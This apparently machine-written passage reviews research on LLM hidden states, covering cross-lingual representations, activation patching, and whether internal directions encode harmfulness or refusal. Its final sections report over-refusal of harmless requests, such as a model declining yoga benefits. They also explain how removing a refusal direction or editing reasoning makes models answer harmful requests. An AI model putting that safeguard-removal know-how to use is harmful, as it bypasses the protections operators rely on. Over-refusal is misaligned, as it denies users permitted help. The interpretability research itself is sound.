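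With arithmetic, Wu and colleagues could vary the wording while keeping an exact answer. The hidden states for "5+3" and "five plus three" were very similar, but they would be similar even if the model only matched each symbol to its name. Comparing "5+3" with "two plus six" is more informative because they share no number but have the same value. The hidden states for these pairs were also more similar than those for pairs with different values. Someone testing arithmetic could use groups of expressions with equal values, since every member has the same correct answer.

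In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers decomposed the internal activity of a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, into features, patterns that they could often link to a concept. When they asked for the opposite of "small" in different languages, the same features for smallness and oppositeness became active, and features for the language of the question helped determine the wording of the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. This compares only two models, but it suggests that results from small open-weight models may understate how much larger models share features between languages.

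Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025) trained models on different mixtures of languages for *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*. They again found that features were highly similar across languages and that processing for the output was language-specific.

Models can develop shared structure even when they are trained separately. In *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space across different languages*, Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025) used three BERT models, each trained only on English, French or Chinese, and gave each one *The Little Prince* in its own language. The directions in separately trained models are arbitrary, so the researchers first used half of the roughly 1,650 sentences to learn a rotation from one model's vectors to another's. On the other half, the correlation between matching sentences, relative to untrained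 models, was small but again peaked in the late-middle layers, at 0.154, compared with 0.054 in the first layer and 0.116 in the last.

In a multilingual BERT, translations were similar without any rotation, and their similarity peaked at layer eight. Zada and colleagues compared 58 languages in the model's middle layer and found that they clustered into families such as Germanic and Romance. The hidden states therefore still encoded the language of the text at the depth where translations were close together.

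### Matching neighborhoods in different places

*The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (Tezuka and Inoue, 2025) compares English with Dutch, Italian, Japanese and Korean using mutual nearest-neighbor alignment. For each English sentence, the method finds the k nearest English sentences and the k nearest neighbors of its translation among the other translations. It then calculates the share of these neighbors that are translations of each other and averages it over all sentences.

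The example below has five sentences, in English and German, with k = 2. Each hidden state is a single number, so the distance between two states is the difference between their numbers.

| Sentence | English state | Nearest two | German state | Nearest two | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. The dog is barking | 0 | B, C | 100 | B, C | 2 |
| B. The cat is asleep | 1 | A, C | 101 | A, C | 2 |
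| C. The horse is running | 3 | A, B | 107 | D, E | 0 |
| D. The train is late | 10 | C, E | 110 | C, E | 2 |
| E. The bus is full | 12 | C, D | 112 | C, D | 2 |

Eight of the ten neighbors match, so the alignment is 0.8. Random neighbor lists would score 0.5 on average here, because each list contains two of only four possible sentences. With 1,000 sentences and k = 5, that average falls to about 0.005.

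In Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Aya Expanse 8B, the alignment between English and each of the other languages peaked in the middle layers. But the alignment measure ignores the distance between the two sets of sentences. In the example, every German sentence is at least 100 away from its English counterpart, while the English sentences all lie within 12 of each other. K-means with two clusters would therefore separate the English sentences from the German ones, even though the alignment is 0.8. Acevedo and colleagues' score also compares neighbors within each set and ignores the distance between the sets.

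The separation does occur for some languages. Tezuka and Inoue plotted 5,000 hidden states, 1,000 from each language, along their two main directions of variation. Dutch and Italian stayed close to English throughout the model. Japanese and Korean moved toward English in the middle layers but stayed partly separate. A tester could subtract each language's average hidden state before clustering, which would make the two sets in the example overlap, but this would be a mistake when testing which language the model replies in.

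Tezuka and Inoue also looked for the neurons that bring the representations of different languages closer together. They scored each neuron by how far it moved hidden states toward the region that a language shares with English, then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, about 0.2% of the total. In Llama 3 8B, this sharply reduced the gap in similarity between translations and unrelated pairs. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers had almost no effect.

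The model's answers got worse too. On questions it had originally answered reasonably well, its score for word overlap with the correct answer had averaged about 0.65. That score fell by 0.49 in Italian, 0.41 in Dutch, 0.15 in Japanese and 0.06 in Korean, while the same intervention on random neurons lowered it by at most 0.04. These neurons clearly matter, but the scores didn't fall most in the languages that lost the most similarity to English. Dutch and Italian kept more of that similarity than Japanese and Korean did, yet their scores fell further. Perhaps the neurons have other functions as well. Activation patching, which replaces one prompt's hidden states with another's, tests more directly whether the model uses the shared part.

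### Near-misses

Most of these comparisons use unrelated sentences as the baseline, which is an easy standard because unrelated sentences differ in topic and vocabulary as well as in meaning. "Can my landlord evict me?" and "Can I evict my landlord?" share a topic and almost every word, but they have different answers. If the hidden states of pairs like this are closer together than those of paraphrases, equivalence classes based on that distance will be useless, even if paraphrases are closer together than unrelated sentences in every layer.

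In a hypothetical layer, paraphrases have an average cosine similarity of 0.90, random pairs 0.70 and near-misses 0.93. Paraphrases score 0.20 above the random-pair baseline, but any cutoff loose enough to group typical paraphrases would also group typical near-misses. Removing the component that all hidden states share doesn't solve this problem. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), for example, standardized each entry of the hidden state using its mean and standard deviation over a large set of sentences. This stops a few large entries from dominating the comparison, but a tester still has to include near-misses.

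Paraphrases don't seem to have similar representations only because they share words. *Representation Interventions Enable Lifelong Knowledge Memory Control in LLMs* (2025) compared paraphrased questions with "hard negatives", different questions chosen for their similar wording. The hard negatives shared more words with the original question than the paraphrases did (an average overlap of 0.61 against 0.51), but the paraphrases were significantly closer to it in hidden-state space. Hard negatives are a better control than random pairs, but telling separate questions apart is easier than telling a question from its own reversal.

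Results for smaller edits are more mixed. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (2025) replaced a word in a sentence with a synonym or an antonym, or inserted a negation, and measured the angle between the sentence vectors before and after. Negation produced relatively large angles, though their size varied between models.

Even if two sentences are close overall, one direction may still separate them. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) used pairs such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", which differ in one word and in whether they are true. Subtracting one hidden state from the other cancels most of what they share, including topic and sentence form, and leaves a signal related to truth. The study did not use negation to make the false sentences because negation activates its own direction, which would have mixed with that signal. A tester who knows which distinction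 matters can therefore compare hidden states along the relevant direction. K-means does not single out that direction, so a large difference in topic can easily outweigh a small difference in truth.

### Which kinds of sameness hidden states preserve

Wu and Khosla (2026), in *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models*, built sets of sentences that were equivalent in one respect and varied in others. They made 150 sets for each of five kinds of equivalence, and each set had one starting sentence and 50 variants. One language model wrote the sentences and another checked them. The study measures agreement between different models, so it does not directly show how close the sentences in a set are within any one model.

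The researchers compared models using representational similarity analysis. For any two models, they computed the distances between all pairs of sentences in each model, then took the rank correlation between the two lists of distances. They used 16 models, from BERT to Mistral-7B, and averaged each sentence's hidden states in the next-to-last layer. The correlation was 0.48 across the starting sentences, which had nothing particular in common. The correlations within the sets follow.

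| What the sentences share | What varies | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|
| task or correct answer | phrasing and framing | 0.52 |
| meaning | words and grammar | 0.50 |
| context in a longer text | the sentence within that context | 0.46 |
| relations between the participants | who or what the participants are | 0.44 |
| grammatical form | words and meaning | 0.33 |

The second row suggests that models represent the 50 paraphrases in a set differently. Two models agree about which paraphrases are closer together about as well as they do for unrelated sentences. If the models had discarded the differences between paraphrases, only noise would remain, and they would not agree. The hidden states thus preserve systematic differences between sentences with the same meaning, at least this late in the model. Those differences may be harmless, but a clustering algorithm can split an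 equivalence class along them.

Wu and Khosla then ran near-miss tests, in which they correlated one model's distances between the original sentences with a second model's distances from the originals to altered versions. The correlation should fall if an alteration moves sentences relative to the others.

The correlation fell from 0.43 to 0.18 when a negation changed, as in "Nobody is riding the bicycle on one wheel" and "A person is riding the bicycle on one wheel". It barely changed when roles were swapped, as in "The president advised the doctor" and "The doctor advised the president". Changing the structure of embedded clauses or the order of two sentences also had little effect.

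This is a problem for the landlord questions, since an internal class might separate a sentence from its negation but still group it with its role-swapped version. The test isn't fully conclusive, because it omits the distance between each sentence and its altered version. The two sentences about the doctor could differ consistently in one direction while keeping almost the same distances to everything else. A probe might then distinguish them, but clustering by overall distance probably wouldn't.

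Word order matters when changing it destroys the sentence. Replacing one model's sentences with paraphrases lowered the correlation only from 0.47 to 0.44, while scrambling their words lowered it to 0.22. In the first layer, however, scrambled sentences matched the originals nearly as well as intact ones, and better than paraphrases. Within the early layers, paraphrases came to match better than scrambled sentences. The effect of negation also grew through the middle of the network and then shrank toward the output. These curves support using the middle layers for classes of meaning, even though they come from comparisons between models.

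The models agreed least about close neighbors. Across 10,000 web sentences, the correlation between models was about 0.53 for all pairs, but only about 0.10 for pairs in which one sentence was among the other's 50 nearest neighbors. Narrow classes built from one model's hidden states may therefore not apply to another model. A tester who can't access a commercial chatbot's hidden states could still use broad groups from an open-weight model, such as topics, but would have less reason to trust narrow ones.

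### The same reading and different answers

A model may answer two prompts differently even when they have the same meaning and look the same on an internal measurement. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) tested Llama-3.2-3B on a counting task with the correct answer 10, phrased in five ways. It used the logit lens to decode a number from the hidden state just before layer 26, near the end of the model.

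| Phrasing | Number before layer 26 | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| original | 10 | 14 |
| "how many" | 10 | 10 |
| list first | 8 | 8 |
| simple | 8 | 8 |
| tally | 8 | 10 |

For two phrasings, the number read from the hidden state at layer 26 was correct, but the model answered only one of them correctly. For the other three, the number was 8, and the model also answered one correctly. Grouping the phrasings by this number reduces within-class disagreement about correctness only from 0.48 to 0.47. Five phrasings of one task in a small model are too few to generalize from, and the number is only one reading of a hidden state with thousands of entries. Still, someone who relied on these classes and tested only the "how many" phrasing would have wrongly passed the original phrasing, which is in the same class.

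## What happens when one prompt's hidden states are swapped for another's

Activation patching tests whether a difference between two prompts' hidden states affects the model's answer. Researchers copy a hidden state from one prompt's run into the other's and see whether the answer changes. Measuring the distance between the states isn't enough, because a small difference may change the answer, while a large one may have no effect after later layers process it.

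### Small distances, different predictions

The distance between hidden states can be a misleading guide to how much a model's predictions differ, as ambiguous words show. "Bear" means one thing in "The grizzly bear caught salmon" and another in "She couldn't bear the weight of her grief". *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) compares the hidden states of such words in GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-32B. In the Qwen model, the median cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between the two meanings rose from 0.38 in the early layers to 0.63 in the middle, then fell to 0.42 in the late layers. But the next-word predictions decoded from each layer kept moving apart and differed most in the late layers. A tester who clustered late hidden states would therefore risk grouping the two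 meanings together in the layers where their predictions differ most.

Scott and colleagues also swapped the word's hidden state between pairs of sentences and checked how many of the model's ten likeliest next tokens matched those of the sentence the state came from. For words with unrelated meanings, 23% to 34% matched after a swap in the early layers. This is little more than chance, since the chosen pairs could already share up to 40%. The match rose to 66% to 79% in the middle layers and at least 95% in the late ones. The late result is almost guaranteed, because the final hidden state at a position determines the next-token probabilities there. The middle-layer result is more informative because it shows that the word's hidden state already carried most of the difference between the two sentences' predictions by then.

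### How activation patching works

Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" but answers "How do I force a Python script to stop running?" A tester runs the second prompt and saves the last token's hidden state after layer 15. They then run the first prompt, replace its last token's hidden state after layer 15 with the saved one, and let the remaining layers run.

If the model now answers, the two hidden states differed in a way that matters for refusal. If it still refuses, the two states may have been equivalent, or the later layers may have picked up the difference from other tokens, such as "kill", that the swap left in place.

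Many swaps change the answer only partly. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026), a study of how added prefixes alter models' verdicts on logical arguments, measures the share of a change that a swap removes. Applied to the Python prompts, its formula is

R = (M_refused − M_patched) / (M_refused − M_answered),

where M is the model's score for refusing minus its score for answering. If M is 4 for the refused prompt, −2 for the answered one and 1 after the swap, then R is 3/6, so the swap removed half of the difference. The study leaves out the final layer, where a swap practically copies the other prompt's output.

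A swap also needs a control, since replacing any hidden state might disturb the answer. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests whether the layers that an instruction changes most are the ones that alter the output. It swaps the hidden states at the five most-changed layers, then at the five least-changed, and compares the effects.

### Swapping the language and the concept

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used patching to test whether Llama 2 7B represents a concept separately from the language it appears in. Each prompt gave five example translations and then a new word to translate. One prompt might ask for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". For each of 200 pairs of prompts, they copied the last token's hidden state from the first prompt into the second,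 one layer at a time.

| Layer of the swap | Likeliest output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Swaps in the first 12 layers didn't change the answer, although the prompts ask for different words in different languages. The last token's hidden state contained the output language only from layer 12, and the concept only from about layer 17. A tester who took the unchanged answer as a sign that the prompts were equivalent would therefore be wrong.

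Dumas and colleagues got the remaining combination, "book" in Chinese, by replacing the hidden states of the word to be translated, from a chosen layer onward, without replacing those of the last token. This worked if the replacement began by layer 15. After that, the last token's hidden states already contained information about the original word.

These results could mean that the model has one representation of "book" for all languages, or that it has a separate one for each language and translates between them. Averaging the hidden states across languages can distinguish these explanations. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a concept vector and a language vector, with (4, 0) for "book" and (0, 1), (0, −1) and (0, 3) for three languages. The three states average to (4, 1), which keeps the concept's value of 4. If concept and language were inseparable, the model couldn't use the average.

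The researchers averaged the hidden states for "book" over five prompts with different input and output languages. Replacing the hidden states for "lemon" with this average raised the probability of the correct Chinese word. Averaging over prompts with different examples but the same two languages did not have this effect, so the benefit came from mixing languages. Five other models, including Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B, showed the same improvement. When the task was to give a definition instead of a translation, the averaged states again worked slightly better than those from a single language.

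This supports grouping prompts by meaning more strongly than similarity scores can, because the model used the shared part to produce its answer. But the experiment covers simple, mostly concrete words. Dumas and colleagues did not test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit" (the feeling of being alone in the woods). A whole request also contains much more than one word.

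The order in which information arrives also depends on the task. *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (2024) found that when a model recalls a fact, such as a country's capital, the last token receives the relation ("capital of") before the language. In the translation task, the language came first. A layer that groups prompts by content in one task may therefore group them by language in another.

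### Different wordings of the same question

Patching can also show where a change of wording takes effect. In *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026) asked four Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models to rate their agreement with 239 policy statements on a scale of 1 to 7. They then reworded the statements without changing the meaning, for instance by turning active sentences into passive ones. In Gemma-3-4B, these rewrites typically moved the rating by 0.6 to 1.2 points, compared with 0.2 to 0.4 points from random sampling.

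For the rewrites that changed ratings often enough to study, copying the last token's hidden state from the original statement into the model's run on the rewrite often restored the original rating. The swap worked best in the middle-to-late layers. Huang and colleagues point out that this shows where a swap is enough to restore the rating, not where the difference began. A tester could still use the result to choose a layer, because by that depth the last token's hidden state reflects the effect of the wording.

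In *StateSwap*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a larger change of wording. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B multiple-choice questions and asked them to pick either the correct options or the wrong ones. Both versions had the same answer key. At the end of each prompt, the researchers added a new token with no learned meaning and recorded its hidden states.

The added token's hidden states overlapped in the early layers, separated clearly by framing in the middle layers, and separated less clearly near the output. Gao and colleagues used 50 training questions to select the layers with the clearest separation, 11 to 20 in Qwen and 21 to 40 in GLM. They then swapped the token's hidden states between the two framings across all of those layers. They tested the swap on 4,607 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge and reasoning benchmark, and 1,015 from MedQA-CH, a Chinese medical exam.

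| Model and test | Accuracy, "correct" framing | Accuracy, "wrong" framing | Right under only one framing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU | 65.5% → 66.5% | 65.4% → 66.3% | 18.3% → 17.6% |
| Qwen, MedQA-CH | 77.1% → 80.3% | 74.4% → 77.5% | 18.6% → 16.0% |
| GLM, MMLU | 66.5% → 69.2% | 68.7% → 72.4% | 21.1% → 17.3% |
| GLM, MedQA-CH | 75.9% → 76.8% | 73.5% → 77.9% | 17.8% → 14.9% |

The arrows point from the original result to the result after the exchange. The last column follows from the accuracies and the overlap between correctly answered questions that Gao and colleagues report. Before the exchange, Qwen's accuracy on MMLU was almost identical under the two framings, but on 18.3% of the questions it was right under one and wrong under the other, which comparing only the averages would not show.

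Swapping the hidden states raised both accuracies in every test. If the swapped states carried the whole difference between the framings, the two accuracies would have changed places and the last column would have stayed the same. The model seems to combine the framing in its own prompt with information from the other one, somewhat as if it had processed the question under both framings. Voting between the two original framings gave a similar benefit on MedQA-CH, with 80.2% for Qwen and 78.9% for GLM. Voting between the two swapped versions did slightly better, at 81.6% and 79.5%, so the swap probably adds something beyond the benefit of combining two answers.

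Some of these gains may come from the model's answers agreeing more often across the two versions of the instruction. Each accuracy figure combines both versions and counts a tie as wrong, so a question counts as right only if the model gets it right with both.

The controls make it unlikely that the exchange merely disturbed the model. Replacing the hidden state with zeros or random numbers changed the responses drastically, while the exchange left most of them similar to the originals. Adding the token without swapping anything barely affected accuracy. Shuffling the framing labels largely removed the separation between the hidden states.

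The effect depended on position in two other controls. The same swap at the prompt's last ordinary token hardly changed the responses, and moving the added token to an earlier position made more than 95% of responses incoherent or invalid. The experiments used only two models, four-option questions and decoding without random sampling. The results support putting the two framings in separate classes for these models, but they don't show that an ordinary prompt's last token would distinguish the framings in the same way.

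Neighborhood scores ignore a constant shift between two sets of hidden states, so they can miss differences that affect the answer. In *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026) gave models the same stories with different questions, such as what topic a story is about or what emotion it expresses. They then added the average difference between two questions' hidden states to every story's hidden state at one layer, which often moved the model's responses toward the second question.

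### Prompts that meet in the middle and part later

*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* decoded the number 10 for two phrasings of the counting task, but Llama-3.2-3B answered them differently. The study traced the wrong answer, 14, to the small neural network inside layer 26. Replacing this network's output with its average over lists of different words changed the answer from 14 to 11, so the network contributes to the error but isn't its only cause.

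Separating the repeated words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars instead of spaces restored the correct answer and reversed the network's effect, which now favored 10 over 14. Layer 26's response must therefore depend on something in the earlier layers that the decoded number doesn't capture. The decoded number was also 10 for lists of 11 and 12 words, so grouping by it would merge prompts with different correct answers. A probe on the full hidden state could still recover the list's length fairly accurately at this depth, though it was trained on only 13 prompts. Swapping the two phrasings' full hidden states just before layer 26 would show whether the missing information is at the last token.

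Hidden states for translations of the same prompt can also diverge in late layers. In *Lost in Multilinguality*, Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 2 7B and BLOOM-560M about 2,619 facts in up to 12 languages. They compared hidden states across languages for the same fact, for facts of the same kind (the capitals of Canada and Spain), and for unrelated facts. In Llama 2, the results of these three comparisons diverged one after another.

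| Layers | Questions with similar hidden states across languages |
|---|---|
| up to about 9 | all of them, partly because every prompt ends with "The answer is:" |
| about 9 to 12 | questions of the same kind, such as the capitals of Canada and Spain |
| about 12 to 28 | the same question |
| after about 28 | the same question, but much less so |

When Llama 2 was asked in Chinese for the capital of Canada, its middle layers decoded to "Ottawa" in English, but it answered "Toronto" in Chinese. On average, when the model answered wrongly, the correct answer ranked high in the middle layers and a wrong one overtook it near the final layer.

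Wang and colleagues tested whether the last layers caused the errors by replacing them with a linear function fitted to correctly answered questions. In Llama 2, the function replaced only the layers after layer 30. Average accuracy rose from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in BLOOM. At least some of the errors therefore arose after the model had already computed the right answer.

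However, late errors may be the minority. *Paths Not Taken* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-3B on 2,862 facts in English and five other languages. In 21.7% of the failures, the correct English answer appeared around layer 21, but the model didn't translate it correctly into the target language. In the other 78.3%, the correct English answer never appeared. Adding a vector that represents the translation task raised the rate of correct translation from 40% to 68%, so the model often could have translated the answer but didn't.

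Newer models still have the problem. *PolyFact* (2026) found the same failure to convert a correct English answer, and reduced it by training a model to answer consistently across languages. *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026) compared the answers of four models, including Llama 4 Maverick, on a scale where 0 means two languages produce the same distribution of answers. The average distance was 0.13 between Spanish and Swedish and 0.28 between Bulgarian and Korean. The distance also varied by subject, from 0.13 for capitals to 0.41 for people's occupations. These figures compare only the answers, so they don't show at which layer the languages begin to diverge.

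### Checking classes at several layers

Classes from a single layer can thus merge prompts that later layers process differently. In Llama 2, classes from layer 10 might group questions about the capitals of Canada and Spain. Classes from layer 20 would probably separate those questions but group the English and Chinese versions of the Canada question, one of which the model answers incorrectly. Classes from layer 30 might separate those two versions as well, but also many translated pairs that the model answers correctly in both languages.

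A tester could cluster the prompts at an early-middle, a late-middle and a late layer, and put two prompts in the same class only if they share a cluster at all three. This rule still gives a partition, and one pass through the model provides all the hidden states. But 20 clusters at each of three layers could produce up to 8,000 classes. The tester would have to check that these classes have lower within-class disagreement than the same number of classes from one layer. If they don't, the extra layers only add tests.

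Distances between hidden states can shrink near the output even as predictions diverge, so the tester should also compare the next-token probabilities, which the same forward pass provides. Two prompts with similar late hidden states but very different probabilities don't belong in the same equivalence class if the first token matters to the property under test. This check covers only the start of the answer, so it works better for a one-word fact than for a long explanation.

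Swapping hidden states for every pair would take more computation than testing both prompts directly, because the tester has to generate a new answer after each swap. Swaps are more useful for choosing which layers to build the classes from. The tester can take a few dozen pairs known to get different answers, swap hidden states at each layer, and note where the answer begins to follow the swapped state. Classes built from much earlier layers may miss the difference between the prompts, at least if they use the same token position.

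The best layers for grouping translations may not be the best for testing safety. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that Llama and Gemma models share safety-related features across languages mostly in the middle layers, while the safety signals are strongest in the late layers. Classes based on the middle layers might therefore group a harmful request with its translation even if the model refuses only one.

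## Grouping requests by harmfulness and by refusal

A model may refuse a harmful request in English but answer its translation. A tester could group the two prompts together because they ask for the same thing, or separate them because the model responds differently. The distinction is easy to overlook because the two groupings match when a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones. Any direction in the model's representations that separates harmful from harmless requests then also separates refusals from answers, so the tester can't tell whether it reflects harmfulness or refusal.

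### One refusal direction, then several

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they subtracted the mean hidden state of harmless requests from that of harmful ones and found one direction that controlled refusal. Removing this direction from the hidden states made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. With it added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

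Later work complicates this picture of refusal as a single number that a tester could divide into bands. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. Some kinds concerned safety, such as hate speech or help with crimes. Others concerned requests that were incomplete, that the model was unable to fulfill, or that treated it as a human. One consisted of harmless requests that models tend to refuse by mistake. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to 0. The safety directions were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

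Yet adding any of the 11 directions had nearly the same effect. The model refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, until it refused almost everything. The wording of the refusals depended on which direction was added. The direction for humanizing requests produced reminders that the model isn't a person, and the one for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Removing the safety direction left many of the other refusals in place. Joad and colleagues conclude that the kinds of refusal share a common core and that each also has its own features.

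The common core may be enough for a tester who only wants to know whether the model refuses. But a tester checking whether the model gives the right reason for refusing would need to separate prompts that could fall in the same band along the core, such as a request for help with a burglary and the question "What did you have for breakfast?"

### The end of the request and the end of the template

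Arditi and colleagues computed their direction from harmful and harmless requests, not from refused and answered ones, so it could in principle have represented harmfulness rather than refusal. Distinguishing the two requires harmful requests that a model answers or harmless requests that it refuses. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) collected such requests in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* and examined their representations at two positions in the prompt.

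Chat software wraps each request in a template, a few fixed tokens that mark where the user's text ends and the reply begins. The first position was the last token of the request, and the second was the last token of the template, directly before the reply. Attention can carry information from the whole request to either position. Zhao and colleagues chose these positions because they had noticed that refusal depends partly on the template tokens between the two.

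The researchers sorted requests that used no tricks to get around refusal into four groups: refused harmful, accepted harmless, refused harmless and accepted harmful. The model behaves as intended only on the first two groups, and its hidden states for those groups formed two reference clusters. They then checked, at each layer, which cluster the hidden states for each of the other two groups were closer to.

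| Group | Closer cluster at the end of the request | Closer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
| accepted harmful | refused harmful | accepted harmless |
| refused harmless | accepted harmless | refused harmful |

Prompts group by harmfulness at the last token of the request, whether or not the model goes on to refuse, and by refusal at the end of the chat template, a few tokens later. Suppose a model refuses "How do I kill a Python process?" Its hidden state at the question mark should resemble those of other harmless questions, but by the end of the template it should resemble that of a refused request for help with murder.

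The first of these results depends on token position. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also covers the other template tokens and the three tokens before them, using averages over the middle layers. The last token of the request was the only position where both misbehaving groups were closer to the cluster matching their harmfulness in every model tested. Averaging hidden states over the whole prompt would therefore mix positions that group prompts differently. The comparison also describes group tendencies, so an individual request can still be closer to the wrong cluster.

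Zhao and colleagues raise another possible explanation for the second result. Perhaps the hidden states at the end of the template still reflect harmfulness, but the model has misclassified some requests. If it misclassified the Python question as harmful, the question's hidden state would fall among those of the harmful requests, and the model would refuse it for that reason. Clustering can't rule this out, because both explanations predict the same clusters.

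### The reply inversion task

The alternative is to change the hidden states and observe how the answer changes. The harmfulness direction is the difference between the mean hidden states of harmful and harmless requests at the last token of the request. Zhao and colleagues reported that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction in Llama 2 was only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees. The two directions are therefore nearly perpendicular, but they are probably related, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.016 in magnitude.

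Adding either direction to a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone don't distinguish the two directions. To tell them apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the model responds to harmless requests with agreement and to harmful ones with refusal.

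| Request | Answer without intervention | After a shift along the harmfulness direction | After adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| to make a cake | No | Certainly (shifted toward harmful) | No |
| to make a bomb | Certainly | No (shifted toward harmless) | No |

The harmfulness direction changed the verdict in both rows. In the second row, adding the refusal direction to the bomb request pushed the model toward "No", which in this task means that making a bomb is harmless. If the refusal direction represented harmfulness, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". It seems instead to promote words of refusal even where they express the wrong judgment.

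A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected online that "No" is an answer here, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. One of the researchers agreed that the refusal direction may be "more shallow" than a decision to decline, and expected mixed replies if the model could answer in its own words. The objection doesn't affect the harmfulness direction, but it means a tester has to decide whether to test for declining or only for sounding like it.

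*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) repeated the task with newer models and only partly replicated the result. Pushing along the harmfulness direction reversed 33% of the verdicts in Qwen2.5-14B and, at first, 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. A stricter run on Llama used pushes of matched size and a random direction for comparison. In that run, the harmfulness direction reversed no verdicts and moved replies toward "safe". The causal evidence is therefore good for some models but doubtful for at least one.

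The measured similarity between the two directions also depends on the layer and the position in the text from which they are taken. Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *HARC*, measured the cosine between them at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It was highest around layer 12 of 32, where the directions are nearly the same, and lowest between layers 20 and 28. They found a similar structure in five model families. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) also found weak similarity between harmfulness and refusal-related directions in longer conversations. In GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, Reblitz-Richardson measured a similarity of 0.16 between harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at a later position. The similarity was 0.98 when both directions were taken from the end of the request and built from overlapping examples.

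The two groupings can differ even where the directions are close, because the tester projects a different hidden state for each. For example, if both use the direction (1, 0), a request whose hidden state is (3, 1) at its last token and (−2, 1) at the end of the template counts as harmful at the first position and as not refused at the second.

### The same prompts in two partitions

An earlier example had 1,000 prompts, of which the model refused 300. Suppose 400 of them are harmful.

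| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 240 | 160 |
| Harmless | 60 | 540 |

If the hidden states at the end of the request separate these prompts perfectly by harmfulness, they reproduce the earlier partition into classes of 400 and 600, where within-class disagreement about refusal is 0.30. If the hidden states at the end of the template separate the prompts perfectly by refusal, the disagreement is 0. Even if this second partition put 5% of the refused prompts and 5% of the answered prompts in the wrong class, the disagreement would be only about 0.09.

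The partition by refusal wins because it comes so close to the outcome. The last template token is the one from which the model computes the first word of its reply, and many refusals open with stock phrases. A tester can read those probabilities directly. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, define a refusal score as

log(P) − log(1 − P),

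where P is the total probability that the reply starts with a typical refusal token, such as "Sorry". If P is 0.9 the score is about 2.2, and if P is 0.1 it is about −2.2. This takes the same single pass through the model as recording the hidden state and needs no clusters. It misses replies that start helpfully and decline later, but nothing in the clustering experiments shows that the hidden state would catch them. The tester also needs observed refusals to build the clusters in the first place.

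At the template token where the study reads the refusal decision, little besides the coming reply seems to vary. Reblitz-Richardson measured the participation ratio of the hidden states, which estimates how many independent directions they vary along. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along those directions, the ratio is (Σλ)² / Σλ². Ten directions with equal variance give a ratio of 10, but if one of them accounts for 90% of the variance and the others share the rest, the ratio is about 1.2. At the template token, the ratio was between 8.6 and 14.7 in four models whose hidden states have thousands of entries. Within the request, it was above 33 in the three models with a reported figure. Classes from the template token may therefore suit tests of refusal but be nearly useless for testing, say, factual accuracy.

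In reasoning models, even a hidden state recorded at the end of the template may not fully determine whether the model refuses. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it replies, and Reblitz-Richardson found that changes to this reasoning could reverse its decision to answer or refuse. In one small test, all 7 harmless requests went from an answer to a refusal. Other reversals went from a refusal to an answer.

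The harmfulness reading is taken at the end of the request, further from the reply, and gives the tester information that the reply doesn't. But harmfulness is only one of the things that move a model toward refusing. Reblitz-Richardson swapped hidden states between closely matched requests, then repeated the swap with only the component along a harmfulness direction. The smaller swap moved the refusal reading 33% as far as the full one in OLMo-3-7B, 38% in Qwen2.5-7B and 59% in Llama-3.1-8B. The samples were small (42 pairs for OLMo and 19 for Qwen), and the study measured the refusal reading inside the model, not the model's replies. Still, two requests with the same harmfulness reading could easily differ in the other things that lead to refusal. For instance, a single alarming word can be enough to make a model refuse.

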